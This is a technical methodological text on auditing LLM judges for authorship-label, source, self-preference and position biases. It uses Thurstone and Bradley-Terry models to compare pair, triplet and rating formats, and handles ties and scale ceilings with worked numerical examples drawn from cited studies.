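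Rotation estimates the average effect of replacing one label with another on these texts, for this judge and this question. The effect on a single text may differ in size or direction, so an audit needs many sets of three texts. The estimate assumes that a label's effect doesn't depend on the label beside it. But the human label might help more next to an AI label than next to an unlabelled text, because the contrast draws attention to authorship. Labels must also be believable. If a text contains an obvious chatbot phrase, a judge may discount the claim that a person wrote it, and the audit would understate the effect of a credible label.

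### Swapping human and AI labels

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, ran a two-label version of this experiment. They took 30 passages from the English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. The judges, 556 people and 13 LLMs, chose the passage that better matched the named style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. In a second study, 14 LLMs judged passages written by all 14 of them and made 17,596 valid choices.

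The table shows how often judges chose the AI's passage. The last column converts these rates into a distance between the two labels, with the noise of the difference set to 1. Swapping the labels moves the advantage from one passage to the other, so the distance is half the change in z-value.

| Judges | Correct labels | No labels | Swapped labels | Human label minus AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
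| 556 people | 47.8% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 0.17 |
| 13 LLMs, GPT-4's passages | 29.8% | 49.4% | 64.1% | 0.45 |
| 14 LLMs, passages by all 14 | 39.9% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 0.33 |

The midpoint of the two z-values estimates how good the AI's passages seemed apart from the labels. It predicts that the human judges would choose the AI's passage 55% of the time without labels, which matches the observed rate. For the 13 LLMs, it predicts 47%, a little below the observed 49%.

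In the first set of labels, "Human-written, by Queneau" named a celebrated author, so the judges might have been responding to his fame. Haverals and Martin repeated the LLM experiment twice, first with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", then with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". The bias was similar in size both times.

One passage had to avoid the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. The LLMs chose that version in 11 of 38 runs when it was correctly labeled and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often under the human label. In the second study, LLMs changed their choice in 32.5% of the 5,846 pairs of judgments in which only the labels differed. Some of those changes are probably ordinary variation between runs, so the shift in the overall rates is better evidence of bias.

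Every labelled prompt contained one label of each kind, so these experiments cannot show which kind caused the gap. The unlabelled prompts cannot show this either, because they remove both labels at once.

### Swapping the names of sources

The same approach works for newspapers, journals and shops. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 LLMs on pairs of news stories or research papers with the same meaning but different named sources. It also tested them on product descriptions attributed to different online shops. The larger models had strong preferences that were similar from model to model. The models' answers when asked directly which source they preferred did not reliably predict which one they chose when it was attached to content.

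The preferences also depended on the paper's subject. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% for papers on computer vision. Some of this difference may be sensible rather than biased, since a medical journal's name is evidence that specialists have checked a medical paper.

Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 news events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles. Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models selected, though many models kept choosing right-leaning articles even when these were labelled with the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. Real articles make the test more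 realistic, but a swapped name may not suit an article's style, so the result is harder to interpret than the one from matched stories.

### When the feature is the judge's own writing

An auditor can tell a judge that it wrote a text, but cannot make the judge the real author without changing the text. Claimed authorship and real authorship therefore need different tests.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removed differences in writing style by having ten LLMs each pick sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. Each judge then rated 40 pairs of sets, one its own and one another model's, under the labels "your own selection" and "another language model", for 4,800 ratings in all. The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. Actual authorship made a difference of only 0.02, but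 the researchers had paired sets that the same judge rated almost equally without labels, so this result is a check on the design and not evidence against self-preference.

The direction of the effect can depend on the question. When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised ratings for novelty and lowered them for feasibility.

Researchers testing real authorship need another way to account for quality, such as comparing only equally good answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 models' answers to 100 tasks, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. They measured how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted the rate at which it chose a designated answer in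 pairs written by other models. The difference ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to zero.

On a sample chosen to be difficult, human experts agreed with 79.8% of the classifications of pairs as equal or unequal. But the two scoring models differed by more than 0.25 points on about half of the individual answers, so many "equal" pairs may not have been equal. When other models wrote both answers in a pair, either can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the share of such pairs on which the judge is consistent. Subtracting this baseline corrects for indecision, but not for a general taste. For example, a judge that likes bulleted lists, and uses them more than other models do, would still appear to favour itself.

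A second option is to compare the judge with a more trustworthy one. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference as the win rate a model gives its own answers minus the win rate three strong LLMs give them. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. The three reference judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen showed no self-preference by this measure, although a comparison with Llama alone would have suggested a mild one. The reference judges agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 test comparisons, so the baseline is uncertain.

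A difference in win rates also depends on how far apart the answers are in quality. On Thurstone's scale, a bias of 0.2 adds 7 percentage points to the win rate if the judge's answer is better by 0.3, but only 1 point if it is better by 2. Converting both win rates to distances on the scale before subtracting avoids this problem if the judge and the reference are equally noisy.

A judge that guesses can look biased. If a model's answers should win 10% of the time but it picks at random, it will choose them 50% of the time and seem to favour itself by 40 percentage points. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by replacing the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs from reproductions of four earlier studies, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the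 measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

Controlling for answer quality can reverse the conclusion about which model is more biased. Chen and colleagues found a self-preference of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. In the reanalysis by Roytburg and colleagues, the smaller model gave about half its vote to its own losing answers, as it did to other models' losing answers. The larger model favoured its own losing answers over others' by 9.2 points. This control is imperfect because two answers that both lose to a third may still differ in quality.

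A third option is to adjust statistically for quality. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had three people rate each answer. Their regression predicts an LLM's rating from the average human rating and the LLM's general leniency, with an added term for the LLM's own answers. That term was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and negative for Llama 3 8B. The proof about comparisons does not rule out this method, because the human ratings supply outside information about quality.

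The adjustment assumes that the LLM's preferences match people's in every respect except self-preference. If the LLM prefers long answers more strongly than people do but writes short ones, that preference could hide real self-preference. Errors in the human ratings also leave some of the quality difference in place, and this remainder can appear as bias in the regression.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided the need for human ratings by changing the judge instead of the text. Judges from four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) made 9,312 judgments comparing answers from all four. The difference between how a judge treated its own family and how it treated the others mostly reflected the quality of the answers, with a correlation of 0.95. By this measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (0.160) and Yi looked unbiased (−0.004).

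The researchers then compared how much support different judges gave the same family. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families therefore received 7.6 percentage points more from their own judge, and the difference across all four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

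This is another form of paired design. The answers stay the same while their relationship to the judge changes, so their average quality cancels out. The remaining preference is relative, since the Qwen judge may be too generous to Qwen or the other three judges may be too harsh on it. The preference may also have a more general cause than shared ancestry. Judges found text from their own model family easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

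## Choosing between pairs, triplets and ratings

Once the texts and labels are ready, the auditor has to decide how many texts to show the judge at once and what kind of answer to ask for. The company's judge picks the better of two texts, so pairs are the obvious format. However, triplets need fewer prompts, and many LLM judges give ratings. Thurstone's model can handle all three, but carelessly converting one format to another can change the measured bias.

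### What each format records

| Format | The judge's answer | Pairwise results |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | The better text | 1 |
| Triplet, single pick | The best of three texts | 2 |
| Triplet, ranking | All three texts in order | 3 |
| Three ratings | A number for each text | 3, some of which may be ties |

If the judge picks H as the best of three, the auditor learns that H beat both N and A, but not how N compares with A. A full ranking provides that comparison, and so does asking for the best and the worst text, because the remaining one must be in the middle. *Development of a Forced-Choice Personality Inventory via Thurstonian Item Response Theory (TIRT)* (Tsaousis and Al-Owidha, 2024) uses the best-and-worst method in a questionnaire with 25 sets of three statements. A student who marks the first statement as most favourable and the second as least favourable produces three results: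 the first beats the second, the first beats the third, and the third beats the second.

Rating three texts 9, 7 and 6 gives the same three pairwise results as ranking them, but ratings of 9, 7 and 7 leave two texts tied. Ratings also record the size of each gap, although a 2-point gap may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale.

Triplets require less reading than pairs. The judge reads six texts to compare three separate pairs but only three texts to judge one triplet, which can also produce three pairwise results. Those results are worth less than three separate comparisons, though.

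### Why one ranking is worth less than three pairs

Three separate comparisons between H, N and A have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes. A ranking of the three has only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, because placing H above N and N above A also places H above A. The two outcomes a ranking excludes are circular triads, in which each text wins one comparison and loses one.

The dependence also appears in Thurstone's equation. H's value minus N's and H's value minus A's both contain H's value, so an unusually high value for H raises both differences. Under Case V with uncorrelated noise, each value has a variance of σ² and each difference has a variance of 2σ². The covariance of the two differences is H's variance, σ², so their correlation is σ²/(2σ²), or 0.5.

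To see the drawback, suppose the judge likes all three texts equally. The measured distance between H and A then depends on H's wins minus A's wins, which is zero on average but varies from one set of comparisons to the next.

| Pattern | H's wins minus A's wins | Number of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| H and A take first and last place | 2 or −2 | 2 |
| H and A are next to each other | 1 or −1 | 4 |
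| Circular triad | 0 | 2 (separate pairs only) |

With separate pairs, all eight patterns are equally likely and the average squared difference is (2 × 4 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0)/8 = 1.5. With rankings, the two patterns with a difference of zero cannot occur, so the average is 12/6 = 2. The true standard error is therefore √(2/1.5) = 1.15 times the one that assumes independence. With 100 rankings, and the noise of the difference set to 1, the true standard error is 0.118 and the one that assumes independence is 0.102. A 95% confidence interval based on the smaller figure would contain the true distance only 91% of the time.

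One ranking of three equally liked texts carries as much information as 2.25 separate comparisons, and a single pick from the three carries as much as about 1.7. Both are more informative than a pair, which provides one comparison. Splitting a ranking into pairs makes the stated uncertainty wrong but does not distort the scores, because each pair still follows Case V.

An auditor can avoid the error by computing the probability of each whole ranking. The order H, N, A occurs when H's value exceeds N's and N's exceeds A's. The differences H − N and N − A contain N's value with opposite signs, so they correlate at −0.5, and for equally liked texts the chance that both are positive is 1/6. Multiplying the probabilities of these two comparisons would give 1/4, and including the comparison of H with A would give 1/8.

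In *Bayesian Thurstonian IRT Modeling*, Heister, Doebler and Frick (2025) compared this approach with older ones in simulated personality questionnaires. They proved that, for sets of three, comparisons between neighbours in the ranking are enough as long as the model forbids impossible patterns. The usual model allowed those patterns because it gave each pair its own free intercept instead of deriving it from the two items. The difference between its estimates and the corrected ones was too small to matter in practice, and leaving out the redundant comparisons greatly reduced computing time.

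### The likelihood for a single pick

When the judge names only the best of three texts, the winner has to beat two rivals with the same value. Suppose H's value is x. If the noise of each item has a standard deviation of 1, N falls below x with a probability of Φ(x − μ_N) and A falls below x with a probability of Φ(x − μ_A). Multiplying these, weighting by how likely x is for H, and adding up over every possible x gives

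P(H is picked) = ∫ φ(x − μ_H) Φ(x − μ_N) Φ(x − μ_A) dx

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and the integral runs over the whole scale. The formula for N or A has the same form. The auditor can use these probabilities to fit the scores by maximum likelihood, as with pairs. The integral has no simple solution, but a computer can evaluate it quickly.

In this unit, the scores from the audit's hand calculation are 0.631 for H, 0 for N and −0.631 for A. With these scores, the judge would pick H in 601 of 1,000 triplets, N in 284 and A in 115. An auditor who splits these picks into pairs records 601 wins for H over A and 115 for A over H, so H appears to win 84% of the time. If the judge compared only H and A, H would win 81% of the time. The triplet figure is higher because a weak text needs an unusually high value to beat even one rival, and it seldom gets one high enough to beat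 two.

The error is uneven across the labels. With the noise of the difference set to 1, row averages from the split picks place H 0.46 above N and N 0.55 above A, when both distances should be 0.45. The gap between H and A is therefore 12% too large, and the auditor would conclude that the AI label hurts more than the human label helps, although the judge treats them symmetrically.

Splitting works better if choices follow a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under Luce's choice rule, each option has a strength, and its chance of being picked is its share of the total strength. With Bradley-Terry scores, this is

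P(H is picked) = e^s_H / (e^s_H + e^s_N + e^s_A)

The odds of H against A are e^(s_H − s_A) whatever the third option is. Among triplets where the judge picks H or A, H is therefore picked as often as it would be in a pair, so splitting each pick into two pairwise results gives the right proportions for the Bradley-Terry model. The two results depend on each other, and the standard errors must account for this.

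For the audit, Luce's rule predicts that the three items will be picked 58%, 28% and 14% of the time, while Thurstone's model predicts 60%, 28% and 12%. Even if the auditor knew the pair scores exactly, they would need about 2,000 triplets to distinguish these predictions. Which model the auditor chooses matters less than using the likelihood that matches it.

### Whether a third answer changes the odds between two others

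Luce's rule has a well-known weakness when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a blue bus, and the city adds a red bus that is otherwise identical to the blue one. Luce's rule predicts that each option will get a third of the trips, but the two buses will more plausibly split the old bus trips and the car will keep half. The example derives from Gérard Debreu's 1960 example about two recordings of the same piece of music.

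*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LLM judges. Eight models answered 200 prompts, and some were close relatives, such as two versions of the same model or two sizes from one generation. Four judges made 138,400 judgments, each time choosing the best of two or three answers. In one kind of triplet, the judge saw answers from two relatives and an outsider. In the other, an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one relative. Under Luce's rule, the odds of the judge choosing the outsider over the remaining relative would be the same in both.

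Including the second relative raised the log-odds of the outsider over the first relative by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), so the second relative's votes came mostly from the first. An increase of this size turns a 50–50 split into about 52.5–47.5. The increase appeared for all four judges and in 51 of 64 combinations of judge and triplet design.

This figure pools choices over prompts, and pooling alone can create such a shift. If two related models do well on the same prompts, they compete most where both are strong, even if Luce's rule holds within each prompt. Within prompts, the average shift was only 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09), though two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed clear shifts of 0.12. An audit that pools many texts under each label is closer to the pooled analysis. If the judge treats unlabelled texts much like those with a human label, including N in a triplet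 could take more picks from H than from A and make a bias towards H look smaller.

Similarity between models also affects paired comparisons. In 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry scores implied. In Thurstone's terms, the noise of such versions is positively correlated, which makes small differences easier to detect. If unrelated models have a correlation of zero, a ratio of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between versions. This violates Case V, which assumes equal correlations for all pairs.

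### Turning ratings into comparisons

To use ratings in a comparison model, an auditor can count the text with the higher rating as the winner. This keeps the order but discards the size of the gap, so the auditor does not have to assume that the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 8 to 9.

Averages depend on that assumption. Suppose two texts with the human label each get a rating of 3, and two with the AI label get 1 and 4. The human label averages 3 and the AI label 2.5. If a rating of 4 stood for a value of 6, the AI label would average 3.5 and be ahead. Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, raises the same difficulty with survey answers about gun control, because the difference between two answers on an ordered scale is not well defined. If each human-labelled text is instead compared with each AI-labelled one, each label wins two of the four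 comparisons under either spacing.

Equal ratings produce ties, and the auditor has to decide how to handle them. Suppose that in 100 comparisons between H and A, H is rated higher in 40, A is rated higher in 20, and they tie in 40.

- Dropping the ties leaves 40 wins out of 60, or 67%, for a z-value of 0.43.
- Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 60 out of 100, for a z-value of 0.25.

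The measured bias falls by two fifths even though the judge's ratings don't change. DiGiuseppe and Flynn (2026), in *Scaling Open-Ended Survey Responses Using LLM-Paired Comparisons*, give each tie to one side at random. On average this gives the same result as counting ties as half wins, but it adds some noise. The difference hardly matters in their data because their six LLMs called ties in only 0.8% to 6.2% of direct comparisons. Bakshi and colleagues had far more ties in the Chatbot Arena votes, and their figure of 1.37 for versions of one model falls to 1.19 if they count ties as half wins.

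Ratings can produce many more ties than direct comparisons of the same texts. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four LLM judges responses that followed their formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. Depending on the judge, 85% to 93% of ratings tied, compared with 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. With this many ties, the result depends almost entirely on how ties are counted. For example, with 6 wins, 4 losses and 90 ties, the z-value is 0.25 if ties are dropped and 0.03 if each counts as half a win.

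The same rating also enters several comparisons, so the results are not independent. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) formed 111,400 usable pairs from 480 rated responses. Sood warns that confidence intervals calculated as if those pairs were independent would be far too narrow.

### Thresholds for ties and graded answers

Instead of choosing a rule for ties, an auditor can model them. In Thurstone's framework, the judge calls a tie when the two values are less than some threshold t apart. With the noise of the difference set to 1 and a true distance of d,

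P(H wins) = Φ(d − t)  and  P(A wins) = Φ(−d − t)

and the remaining probability goes to ties. In the example with 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties, the z-values of 40% and 20% are −0.253 and −0.842. Solving the two equations gives d = 0.29 and t = 0.55. The estimate lies between the results of the two simple rules and has the advantage of also predicting how often other pairs will tie.

In 1970, Roger Davidson published a version of the Bradley-Terry model that gives ties their own strength, alongside the strengths of the two items. For a single pair, it puts the distance between the items at ln(40/20) = 0.69, the same as the ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives if the auditor drops the ties. With more pairs, ties affect the scores because the model predicts more of them between close items. Bakshi and colleagues use Davidson's model to estimate separately how often related models tie and how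 decisive the other votes are. They find that related models tie more often and that the other votes are more decisive.

Allowing ties can make a small bias easier to measure. If the judge calls a tie only when it sees little difference, and does so in about 45% of comparisons between equally good texts, 100 answers give as much information about that bias as 127 forced choices. This benefit disappears if the judge uses ties to avoid a decision, or if ties arise because it gives nearly every text the same rating.

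More thresholds allow graded answers. An auditor might ask whether H is much better, slightly better, slightly worse or much worse than A, and treat the four answers as four ranges of the difference between the values. If the judge answers "much better" or "much worse" in about a third of comparisons, 100 graded answers detect a small bias as well as almost 140 plain choices. This gain depends on the judge using the word "much" consistently.

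The same idea works for single ratings if the model places thresholds along the hidden scale. With ratings from 1 to 10, the judge gives an 8 when a text's value falls between the seventh and eighth thresholds. Suppose 60% of human-labelled texts and 40% of AI-labelled texts get at least an 8. Their z-values are 0.25 and −0.25, so the labels are about 0.51 apart, with the noise of each item set to 1. If 16% and 7% get at least a 9, the distance at that threshold is 0.48. The similar distances support explaining the ratings by a single shift on the hidden scale.

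*Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes* (2026) also uses cutpoints, and points out that stretching or shrinking a rating scale doesn't change the share of ratings on each side of a cutpoint as long as the order stays the same. Cutpoints can also reveal a change that the median misses. For example, a model update might cut the share of answers with the lowest rating from 20% to 10% while the median stays at 3.

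### Compressed and bounded scales

LLM judges often use only a few of the numbers available to them. GPT-4.1 nano gave 0.85 to 61% of the responses in Sood's data, and the correlation between its ratings and GPT-5's was only 0.39. Such coarse ratings obscure small biases, because two texts can differ on the hidden scale and still get the same number. Tripathi and colleagues address this by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the model's own probabilities. If a judge gives a 7 a probability of 0.6 and an 8 a probability of 0.4, its rating is 7.4.

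The ends of a scale can also make a bias appear where there is none. Suppose the judge values every unlabelled text at 4.5 on a scale that stops at 5, and the AI label raises half of the texts by 1 and lowers the other half by 1. The average effect is zero, but the raised texts can score only 5 while the lowered ones score 3.5. The average rating therefore drops to 4.25, and the label appears to lower the texts' value. Converting the ratings to comparisons with the unlabelled texts correctly shows no average effect, because the labelled texts win half of the comparisons and lose half.

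*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, shows how much results can depend on how a judge uses the bottom of a rating scale. Its main results are treatment scores minus control scores. The first judge gave the control replies an average of 0.29, while the second, which rarely gave a 0, gave them 1.21. For the two Claude models, whose control scores had been the lowest, the difference became negative on all three dimensions under the second judge. The judges ranked the chatbots in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed on statistical significance in only 14 of 24 tests. The likely cause was that the second judge applied one clause of the scoring instructions too widely.

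Researchers can test whether a ceiling explains a shift in ratings. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (August 2026) examines how earlier scores affect a judge's ratings. The ratings shifted downwards, which a ceiling might explain, since ratings near the maximum of 5 have more room to fall than to rise. The paper therefore compares the shift with the distance between the original ratings and the maximum. Before adjustment for other factors, ratings fell more near the ceiling. However, ratings further from it still fell by an average of 0.23 points, so the ceiling alone could not account for the effect.

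Another remedy is a Tobit model, which treats an answer at the end of the scale as "at least 5" or "at most 1" and estimates where the hidden value would have been. *The As-If Machine* (2026) applies one to an experiment that compared the attitudes of people given a personalised AI-generated story about policy risks with those of a placebo group. In its second study, the story raised the share of people who gave the maximum answer by 7 to 11 percentage points on all seven questions, and the Tobit model gave larger effects than ordinary regression. The correction assumes a shape for the hidden distribution beyond the end of the scale, and no answers there can be used to check that assumption.

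Even away from the ends of the scale, a point doesn't represent a fixed difference in quality. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated correct answers 1.59 points higher than incorrect ones on a five-point scale. When they could see the right answer, the gap was 3.30 points. A half-point bias would be large compared with the first gap but modest compared with the second.

Ratings from several judges also need a correction for severity, meaning how low each judge marks in general. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits LLMs that grade essays and finds that judges differ more in severity than their similar correlations suggest. Its statistical model gives each judge its own severity score. Constant severity cancels out when an auditor compares ratings from the same judge, so the auditor can avoid the problem by never comparing one judge's rating of H with another judge's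 rating of A.

### Whether pairs amplify superficial preferences

A judge that sees two texts side by side can detect small differences, including ones that should not count. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of chatbot responses and rewrote the one each judge liked less, making it sound more confident, wordier or more flattering. The judges then switched their preference to the rewritten response in about 35% of direct comparisons, but when they rated the responses separately, the order switched in only 9% of cases.

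Some of this difference may come from insensitivity. A judge that gives most responses the same rating will rarely change their order, whether or not there is good reason to. The responses were also open-ended, so some rewrites may have actually improved them, and some verdicts would probably have switched after any rewrite.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, avoid part of this problem by checking judges against human choices. One test set has 319 pairs in which the worse response looks better on the surface, and the other has 1,131 human judgments of ordinary chatbot responses. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

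| Judge | Misleading pairs, rated separately | Misleading pairs, compared directly | Ordinary pairs, rated separately | Ordinary pairs, compared directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Direct comparison improved the judges' verdicts on ordinary responses and worsened them on misleading ones, though the strongest judge lost only 2 points. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts, the judge's written explanation correctly described a weakness of the response it went on to choose. Having the judge assess each response separately before comparing them raised GPT-4o mini's agreement on the misleading pairs from 68% to 78%, but lowered it slightly on the ordinary ones. The ordinary test may overstate the benefit of direct comparison, since whole-number ratings can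 tie when people have a preference.

Comparisons also seem to give finer resolution than ratings, but part of that advantage may come from collecting more judgments. DiGiuseppe and Flynn had six LLMs judge how well 1,400 people explained changes in interest rates. Scores from direct comparisons correlated at 0.95 between the two largest models, while ratings from 0 to 10 correlated at 0.85. Several models used only a few of the eleven ratings. But each comparison score drew on about 30 to 40 judgments and each rating on one, so averaging alone would make the comparison scores more consistent. Repeating each rating 30 times would have been a fairer test.

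Auditors may keep much of the advantage of comparisons if they collect ratings and convert them into comparisons afterwards. In Sood's data, when GPT-4.1 nano rated two responses differently, it gave the higher rating to the one GPT-5 preferred 74% of the time. For two responses to the same prompt, the figure was 85%, but it is based on only 26 pairs because another 23 were tied.

Stronger superficial preferences in pairs are not necessarily a fault of the format for an audit. If the company's judge compares texts in pairs and this makes the author label matter more, the extra bias will affect the company's decisions, so the audit should measure it. Ratings would then understate the bias. An audit with pairs could also overstate the bias of a judge that the company uses only to give ratings.

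### Which formats LLM audits use

Pairs are the most common format. Thurstone models of triplets come mostly from personality testing. Tsaousis and Al-Owidha, for example, fitted one to the answers of 823 students. LLM studies that show more than two options at once tend to use models related to Luce's rule instead. Bakshi and colleagues fitted their triplets with a nested logit, which extends the rule by grouping similar options together.

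Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the format can reverse a bias. An earlier benchmark of charitable aid had found that LLMs favoured minority applicants in separate ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five models job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients that differed only in names suggesting race and gender. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four cases at once. The researchers analysed the rankings with ordinary regression and with a model that applies Luce's rule to the choice of first place, then to the choice of second place among the remaining cases, and so on.

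The reversal did not appear. In hiring, names suggesting a Black applicant raised ratings by 0.047 points, about half the effect in the earlier benchmark, and the increase was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Rankings showed no detectable racial difference. The method could detect larger effects, since it measured a planted disparity of 0.5 places as 0.48. In lending and emergency care, however, it could have missed a ranking penalty as small as the one in the earlier benchmark.

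When the four applications were identical apart from the names, the models ranked them all equal every time. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so these ties do not show that the models were hiding a racial preference. The prompt allowed ties, and forbidding them would have forced an arbitrary ranking that might reflect only the order in which the applications appeared. The useful evidence came from sets of applications that also differed in quality, with each group of names appearing equally often at every level of quality. Rotating the three author labels over different texts follows the same principle.

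Pairs match the real task of the company's judge and need the fewest assumptions. Ranking triplets could be a cheaper second measurement if the auditor treats each ranking as one observation and checks whether the judge prefers the middle of the three texts.

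## Choosing the order of options, the repeats and the pairs to compare

An LLM judge may favour the first, middle or last text in a prompt, whatever the texts contain, so the auditor has to decide which orders to run. The auditor also has to decide how often to repeat each prompt and which items to compare. These decisions can change the size of the measured bias, and they account for most of the cost of an audit.

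### Adding position to the model

Suppose H beats A in 90% of comparisons when H comes first and in 50% when H comes second. The judge seems to like H, and it also seems to like the first place. Thurstone's model can separate the two with one extra term, b, which raises the value of whichever text comes first. With the noise of the difference set to 1 and a distance of d between H and A,

P(H wins when first) = Φ(d + b)  and  P(H wins when second) = Φ(d − b)

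The z-values of 90% and 50% are 1.28 and 0, so d + b = 1.28 and d − b = 0. The preference for H and the position effect are therefore both 0.64.

A simpler approach is to average the two orders. H then wins 70% of the time, which corresponds to a distance of 0.52, almost a fifth less than 0.64. Averaging gives neither text an advantage from its position, but it pulls the win rate towards 50%. The bell curve is thin in its tails, so being shown first adds fewer percentage points to the win rate of a text that is already likely to win than being shown second takes away.

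In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of this shrinkage for the Bradley-Terry model. Let D be the share of the time a judge picks the first of two equally good responses, minus the share it picks the second. When the responses are close in quality, averaging multiplies the measured preference by about 1 − D². A judge that picks the first response 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so about 36% of its preference remains. In Thurstone's model the corresponding factor is e^(−b²/2), or 44% for the same judge. A label bias of 0.2 would then be measured as about 0.09, and this judge would seem less biased than another with the same preference and no position effect.

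The formula fits real judges closely. Liu and colleagues estimated position effects on 594 prompts, then measured how strongly 15 judges responded to quality on 198 other prompts, with and without the position term. The ratio of the two results was close to 1 − D² for each judge. Including the position term also reduced prediction error on new comparisons by 14% to 23% across four datasets. On one of them, the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, it moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 in the ranking, in line with human votes.

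*DIAL* (2026) traces the idea of a position term to Davidson and Beaver's 1977 extension of the Bradley-Terry model. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that any minimal system for comparing models include a position term rather than rely on average win rates.

The auditor can estimate b because the order varies while the texts stay the same, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* points out. If H always came first, the auditor could estimate only the sum d + b and would report a bias of 1.28. Adding terms can make a model less accurate. On a simulated judge with no bias, a model that estimated bias terms found 79% of the best items, compared with 86% for the plain model. A position term reduces accuracy only slightly if every pair appears equally often in both orders, because errors in b then have almost no effect on d.

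If the company shuffles the texts before each comparison, H will win 70% of the time, so the averaged figure is the one to report for the company's decisions. The fitted figure of 0.64 is better for comparing judges because it describes the judge's preference without the effect of position.

### How position effects vary

The order of the options often changes which one a judge picks. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each, showing every pair in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, they picked the same position both times, and so chose a different option, in between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs.

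A judge choosing at random would pick the same position in both orders half the time, so a high figure does not prove a position effect. Which position the judge favours is more informative. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used pairs of summaries, GPT-4o-mini picked the second summary in both orders for 273 pairs and the first in both orders for 27. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts were 794 and 1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, with 68 and 38.

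The direction of the position bias can also change with the quality of the options. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, tested nine models on wall colours for a child's room, and three of them on résumés too. They sorted the options into four levels of quality and had the models compare options from the same level. In pairs, the models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The quality level at which the preference switched differed between models. For résumés, Llama 3 8B favoured the first candidate in the top two levels, while GPT-4o-mini did so only in the top one.

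Triplets gave more varied results. The models again favoured the first place when the options were good, but favoured a later place, sometimes the middle, when the options were poorer. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o-mini chose the middle colour every time at the second-lowest level, and it preferred the middle résumé at three of the four levels. At one level, Llama 3 8B never chose the middle colour and split its choices evenly between the first and last.

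These results probably overstate how much position matters in ordinary comparisons, because the researchers looked for options of similar quality and selected colour pairs whose winner changed with the order. But an audit also compares texts of similar quality, so the auditor should expect strong position effects too.

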